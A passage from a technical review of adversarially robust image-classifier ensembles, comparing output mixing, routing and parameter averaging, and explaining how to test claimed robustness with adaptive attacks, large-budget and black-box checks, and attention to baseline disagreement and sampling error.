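Generalist++ is ahead on both accuracies in all three columns. The second row is the most useful comparison because that network is trained on the same two kinds of image. Separating them raises the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 1.8 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.0. Some of this gain may come from the slow averaging, which is known to improve single networks too. A comparison with an adversarially trained network that used the same averaging would have isolated the effect of separating the images.

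The gains are smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48% and its accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255 rose from 34.96% to 35.88%.

Stronger baselines are also available. Compared with the better-trained ResNet-18 on RobustBench, Generalist++ is 3.4 points more accurate on clean images and 6.4 points less accurate under attack. By the break-even formula, its expected accuracy is higher if attackers alter fewer than about 35% of images.

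At prediction time the merged network is a single network, with no combiner, gate or second model. Training it takes about 13% more computation than adversarial training with a ten-step attack, using the earlier count of passes. The increase is small because the clean network needs no attacks.

### Accuracy, cost and control

The published accuracies are hard to compare across the three approaches because the networks differ greatly in size. MixedNUTS on CIFAR-10 has about 500 million parameters, many times more than a ResNet-18. The closest match is between the fixed mixture of two WideResNet-34-10 models and the Generalist++ WideResNet-32-10, both tested with 20-step PGD. The mixture had about 89.2% clean and 53.7% robust accuracy at one setting, and 92.5% and 50% at another. Generalist++ had 91.03% and 56.88%, which is above the line between those two points, and it runs one network instead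 of two. MixedNUTS would probably narrow the gap, since it improves on the fixed mixture.

| | Output mixing | Routing | Parameter averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks run per image | Two, or three with adaptive smoothing | Nine in Divided We Fall, two of eight in the dual model | One |
| Changing the balance after training | Change a, or repeat a short search | Change a in the dual model, retrain Divided We Fall | Train again |
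| Can use existing models | Yes | As a starting point | No |
| Main weakness | Depends entirely on the robust model's margins | Robustness uncertain because the attacks look weak | Balance fixed during training |

Output mixing suits a builder who already has a strong robust model and an accurate clean one, or who expects the rate of attacks to change. Parameter averaging is better when prediction must use little compute, but both networks must have the same design, which rules out adding a large pretrained classifier later. Routing has the weakest case so far. A gate could in principle send every image to the model that handles it best, but neither of the two routed designs has been shown to do this under a strong attack.

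The detection mode of Bui and colleagues, which rejects suspicious images, is another option if a person can review the rejected images.

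## Testing whether the measured robustness is real

In the tests in Divided We Fall, an undefended network kept 37% accuracy under PGD, which shows why the attack needs testing as well as the defence. Ensembles need particular care because gradients can go wrong in the combiner and an attack may have to fool several models with one change to the input.

A sound test has five steps:

1. Attack the whole ensemble through the combiner it will use in practice.
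2. Run AutoAttack on the same combined output.
3. Write an attack for this particular defence, aimed at the part most likely to block gradients.
4. Raise the budget far beyond 8/255 and check that accuracy falls to zero.
5. Check that black-box attacks do no better than white-box ones.

Steps 4 and 5 test the attacks rather than the ensemble.

### Attacking through the combiner

An ensemble that averages its models' probabilities is easy to attack because gradients pass through the average to every base model. A common mistake is to pass the averaged probabilities to attack code that takes raw scores. The code then converts them to probabilities a second time. With ten classes, a prediction of 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else becomes 0.23 for "dog" and 0.085 for each other class, and the gradients shrink too. Passing the logarithms of the averaged probabilities avoids this.

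A majority vote has no useful gradient, since a tiny change to the picture usually leaves every vote unchanged. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by attacking the average of the networks' probabilities in EMPIR, an ensemble of three networks that store numbers at different precisions and vote. After 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, EMPIR's accuracy was 1.5%. Its original evaluation had found 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps at a budget three times as large.

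The models' average output only approximates their majority vote. If two models score a picture of a dog slightly higher for "cat" and the third scores it much higher for "dog", the vote is "cat" but the average still favors "dog", so the attack keeps changing a picture that already fools the ensemble. An evaluator should check the vote at every step and keep any picture that the ensemble misclassifies.

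Combined defences still need to be tested with such attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on two ensembles whose parts were meant to cover each other's weaknesses, and on a third that combined unrelated detectors. All three failed under small changes to the input.

### Where AutoAttack is enough

AutoAttack seems to be nearly as strong as the best current attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that combining up to 17 attacks lowered the robust accuracy of top-ranked CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.99 points compared with AutoAttack.

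That is weaker evidence for ensembles with unusual combiners or random components. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack also does not show how many adversarial examples it has missed. A high score can result from a strong defence or a weak attack, so the third step is necessary.

### ADP under a longer attack

An adapted attack need not be complicated. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had already faced attacks meant to be adapted to them. For ADP they started from the released CIFAR-10 ensemble and its own test code, at a budget of 0.01:

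| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Original ten-step PGD | 48 |
| Step size three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7 |
| Brendel–Bethge attack on what remained | 5 |
| The same, repeated a few times | 0 |

The original step size was a tenth of the budget, so ten steps could move a pixel value by at most one budget. From a random start half a budget below the original value, the attack could get no further than half a budget above it. This may explain why attacks in the ADP results tended to do more damage from the unaltered picture than from a random start, which Tramèr and colleagues found odd. The reported figures at a budget of 0.02, 30.4% for ADP and 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model, implied that ADP was more robust, which they also thought unlikely.

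The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Tramèr and colleagues started from pictures with changes of up to 0.15. Bui and colleagues object that this is far stronger than the attacks ADP trains on, which have budgets of 0.01 to 0.05. They also object that the starting pictures alone reduce accuracy to 0.1%, so the Brendel–Bethge attack contributes very little.

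A picture that ends within the stated budget of 0.01 is a valid adversarial example wherever the search began. The objection would be right if the starting pictures themselves counted as successes. PGD had also cut accuracy from 48% to 7% before the disputed attack was used. The 48.4% that the ADP paper reports at this budget is for an ensemble trained on clean images, so the range of 0.01 to 0.05 doesn't apply to it.

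Bui and colleagues ran their own version of the test on adversarially trained ensembles of three ResNets. When the test started from changes of up to 8/255, ADP and plain ensemble training kept 38.3% and 39.3% accuracy, respectively. When it started from changes of up to 16/255, they kept 4.3% and 4.2%. Whichever start is fairer, ADP's penalty did not meaningfully improve accuracy in this test.

### Attacks that reweight the base models

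When base models have different gradients, an attack that follows the sum of those gradients can stall. Suppose the loss gradients of three models with respect to one pixel are +2, +1 and −3. They add up to zero, so PGD doesn't change the pixel. If the attacker ignores the third model, the sum is +3, and raising the pixel value increases the loss of the other two. That may be enough to change the ensemble's prediction.

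*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) introduced an attack that reweights the base models' gradients in this way. The paper tested defences that train base models to limit the transfer of attacks between them, such as ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, and combined the models by averaging probabilities, averaging raw scores or voting. Under this attack, most of the defences had robust accuracy at or near 0% for budgets up to 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The paper concludes that the standard attacks of the time greatly overestimated the robustness of such ensembles.

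These results show that gradients pointing in different directions can make PGD less effective against an ensemble without making the ensemble more robust. A diversity penalty may still be useful alongside adversarial training.

### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" case

The defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines the layers of one network instead of several networks. It stacks noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and adds a small classifier to each of several layers. A combiner called CrossMax then merges their raw scores:

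1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score across the layers.
3. For each class, return the third-highest value.

The aim is to prevent one overconfident layer from determining the prediction. But the result for each class depends on only a few of the scores, and a slight change to the image can change which ones. PGD then follows a gradient that may be useless one step later.

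When an attack with no limit on its budget pushes a blank image towards "cat", the result often has cat-like features if the network is robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that such images can also come from a network with little robustness. The defence had looked convincing because it produced these images and kept high accuracy under AutoAttack, all without adversarial training.

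They began with two tests for gradient masking. First, they plotted the loss over a flat slice of the input space around an image. The surface was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random noise, but a significant local minimum remained. Second, they replaced the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

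They then built a stronger attack in stages and measured accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| 500-step PGD | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
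| Best of this and a second adapted attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

None of the techniques was new, and replacing the combiner, CrossMax, made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The attacker computes the image changes on a copy of the defence with the combiner replaced, then runs the altered images through the real defence, so CrossMax cannot disrupt the gradients.

An earlier version of the evaluation had a serious bug of its own. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 budget from the end of the previous one instead of from the original picture. After two stages a pixel value could be off by 16/255, and the final changes were ten times larger than allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the mistake. The corrected version saves the altered pictures to disk, and a separate script tests them against the original defence and data. Zhang and colleagues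 recommend this practice to other evaluators. Such a script can also confirm that no pixel value has moved by more than 8/255.

### Larger budgets and black-box attacks

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can get more than 10% of CIFAR-10 right. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace a ship with a dog. If measured accuracy stays well above 10% at either budget, the attack is failing.

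Tramèr and colleagues found such a case in an ensemble that assigns each class a code word and trains each network to predict part of it. The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and took the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. The measured accuracy was high because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing part of the chain and changing the loss brought accuracy below 20% at a budget of 0.031. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts, brought it below 5%, where the original paper had reported 57%.

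Gradient masking can occur even without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to recognise whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Three convolutional networks kept some accuracy under white-box attack even when the attacker could change the image without limit, because the computer rounded gradients to zero. A loss built from differences between the networks' raw scores solved the problem.

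Passing the large-budget test does not prove that the measured robustness is real. Attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere with no limit on perturbation size worked well enough to produce images of cats, yet AutoAttack missed most of the defense's adversarial examples at a budget of 8/255.

Synergy-of-Experts failed the black-box check at its largest budget, where Square Attack did more damage than the gradient attacks. Bui and colleagues' tests of two small convolutional networks, with promoting turned off, show how the check works. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

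| Demoting weight | 100-step PGD (%) | SPSA (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3 | 44.4 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 5.3 | 0.2 |

At a weight of 5 (the detection mode), SPSA does far more damage than PGD, so the PGD figure of 26.1% is certainly too high. At a weight of 2, the ensemble passes the check, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 1.6%. Failing the check therefore proves that the white-box attack is too weak, but passing it is little evidence that the measured robustness is real.

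### What the gap between PGD and AutoAttack means

Published ensembles differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose when the test changes from PGD to AutoAttack. Each of these has three small ResNets and a budget of 8/255 or almost exactly that:

| Ensemble | PGD steps | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 10 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 1.0 |
| AUTE | 10 | 56.1 | 53.5 | 2.6 |
| CEAT, λ = 1 and μ = 5 | 20 | 59.25 | 51.75 | 7.5 |
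| Bui and colleagues, robustness mode | 250 | 48.6 | 20.8 | 27.8 |

If both attacks used the same pictures, the gap is the minimum share of pictures on which PGD missed an adversarial example. We can't tell from the gap why PGD missed them, but sometimes it had too few steps. When Huang and colleagues used 100 steps instead of ten, AUTE's gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.6.

In other cases PGD moves in a poor direction, because it usually raises the loss on the true class without trying each wrong class separately. For one small convolutional network with adversarial training, Bui and colleagues measured 38.0% accuracy under ordinary PGD, 26.0% when PGD targeted every class in turn, and 25.1% under AutoAttack, so targeting closed nearly the whole gap. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a related problem with losses that combine a term for the true class and a term for the strongest wrong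 class. If one term has a much larger gradient, that term largely determines the attack's direction. For six defences, attacking the terms separately lowered accuracy to more than two points below what the best earlier attack had reached.

The 28-point gap is more likely to come from the training or test code that all these models shared than from promoting and demoting, because a single ResNet in the same tests fell 25 points, from 41.4% to 16.1%.

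A defence can still be useful when its accuracy is much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. CEAT loses 7.5 points but still classifies more than half of the images correctly under AutoAttack. However, PGD results shouldn't be used to choose between CEAT and a method with a smaller gap.

A very narrow gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy can also be suspicious. The TRADES ensemble scores 48.7% under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, whereas the original TRADES network fell from 56.61% under 20-step PGD to 53.08% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. Some of AUTE's larger ensembles scored higher under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. The AutoAttack runs in the AUTE paper may have been too weak.

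### Why published baselines disagree

Deng and Mu report 9.10% AutoAttack accuracy for TRS on CIFAR-10, while Li and colleagues report 39.06%. A new method with 35% accuracy would appear to beat TRS by about 26 points or trail it by about 4, depending on which figure is used for comparison.

Size can't explain the difference, because Deng and Mu used eight ResNet-20 models and Li and colleagues used three. The larger ensemble should, if anything, be more robust. The attacks are also nearly the same, with budgets of 8/255 and 0.031. The other methods that both papers tested provide a further check. Each cell gives accuracy under 20-step PGD, then under AutoAttack, in percent:

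| Method | Deng and Mu, eight models | Li and colleagues, three models |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 39.63 / 35.53 | 45.98 / 36.05 |
| GAL | 41.72 / 36.76 | 42.56 / 34.70 |
| DVERGE | 41.39 / 39.20 | 48.72 / 44.27 |
| TRS | 12.32 / 9.10 | 45.74 / 39.06 |

The AutoAttack results for ADP and GAL agree to within about two points, so the two tests seem comparable. For TRS, the PGD results differ as much as the AutoAttack results do, which suggests that the difference comes from the training.

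Li and colleagues list TRS among the methods that train on attacks against the whole ensemble. Deng and Mu don't say whether they used released models or released code for TRS. The original TRS method works without adversarial training, and its paper reports 15.1% under PGD at a budget of 0.02, so 12% at the larger budget of 8/255 is plausible for a version with little or no adversarial training. The two groups most likely used the name TRS for models trained in different ways.

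For ADP, the two papers' results are close under PGD but far apart under AutoAttack. Bui and colleagues' ensemble of three ResNets scored 45.1% under PGD, within a point of Li and colleagues' result, but only 17.6% under AutoAttack, about half of Li and colleagues' score.

Copying a baseline result from another paper is risky even when the method, dataset and budget match. It is safer to retrain the baseline with the same data, schedule and type of training attack as the new method, and to test both with the same code.

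### A better trade-off or another point on the curve

An ensemble with higher clean and robust accuracy than another has a better trade-off, provided that the test is sound. On CIFAR-10, iGAT raises both the clean and robust accuracy of ADP.

When each ensemble wins on one measure, a straight line between two known settings gives a fair standard. CEAT has 89.14% clean and 46.74% AutoAttack accuracy at one setting, and 85.74% and 51.75% at the other. Suppose a rival has 87% and 48.5%. Neither CEAT setting beats it on both measures. But a builder could keep both versions of CEAT and choose between them at random for every picture, using the more robust one 63% of the time. The expected clean accuracy would be 87%, and the expected robust accuracy would be at least

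$$0.37\times 46.74 + 0.63\times 51.75 = 49.9\%$$

The attacker doesn't know which version will classify the picture, so one change has to work against both. The rival is therefore worse than choosing at random between two existing ensembles. (As with any robust accuracy, this assumes that AutoAttack found nearly all the adversarial examples.)

A result at one budget may not hold at another. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training improved robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01 but lowered it at 0.03. When Scionis and colleagues changed the budget for pixel-value attacks on ImageNet, all ten models in their ranking moved by at least two places. They recommend attacks that find the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each picture, because one run then gives the accuracy at every budget.

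### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain result when it runs on a limited number of test images. If the true robust accuracy is a and the test uses n images drawn at random, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 50%, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error (points) | Rough 95% range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 40 to 60 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 47 to 53 |
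| 10,000 | 0.5 | 49 to 51 |

One hundred images were enough to show that the robust accuracy of Ensemble Everything Everywhere on CIFAR-10 was much lower than 61.8%, because it fell by 51 points. That sample would be too small to reliably distinguish two ensembles only a few points apart.

If two ensembles are each tested on 1,000 separate images and both accuracies are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, which is larger than the standard error of either accuracy alone. Testing both on the same images reduces this error, because only the images that one ensemble gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. For example, if only ensemble A is right on 60 of 1,000 images and only ensemble B is right on 40, A leads by two points with a standard error of about one point, less than half the error with separate images. Papers rarely publish results for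 each image, so readers usually can't do this calculation themselves.

Bui and colleagues' robustness mode was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than plain ensemble training under AutoAttack on 1,000 images. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.8 points, so the ranking could easily change with another thousand images.

Deng and Mu average five training runs, which reduces the effect of a lucky random seed. But if all five runs were tested on the same 1,000 images, an unusually easy or hard set of images would affect every result. Showing that one method is half a point better than another requires several training runs and the full test set.
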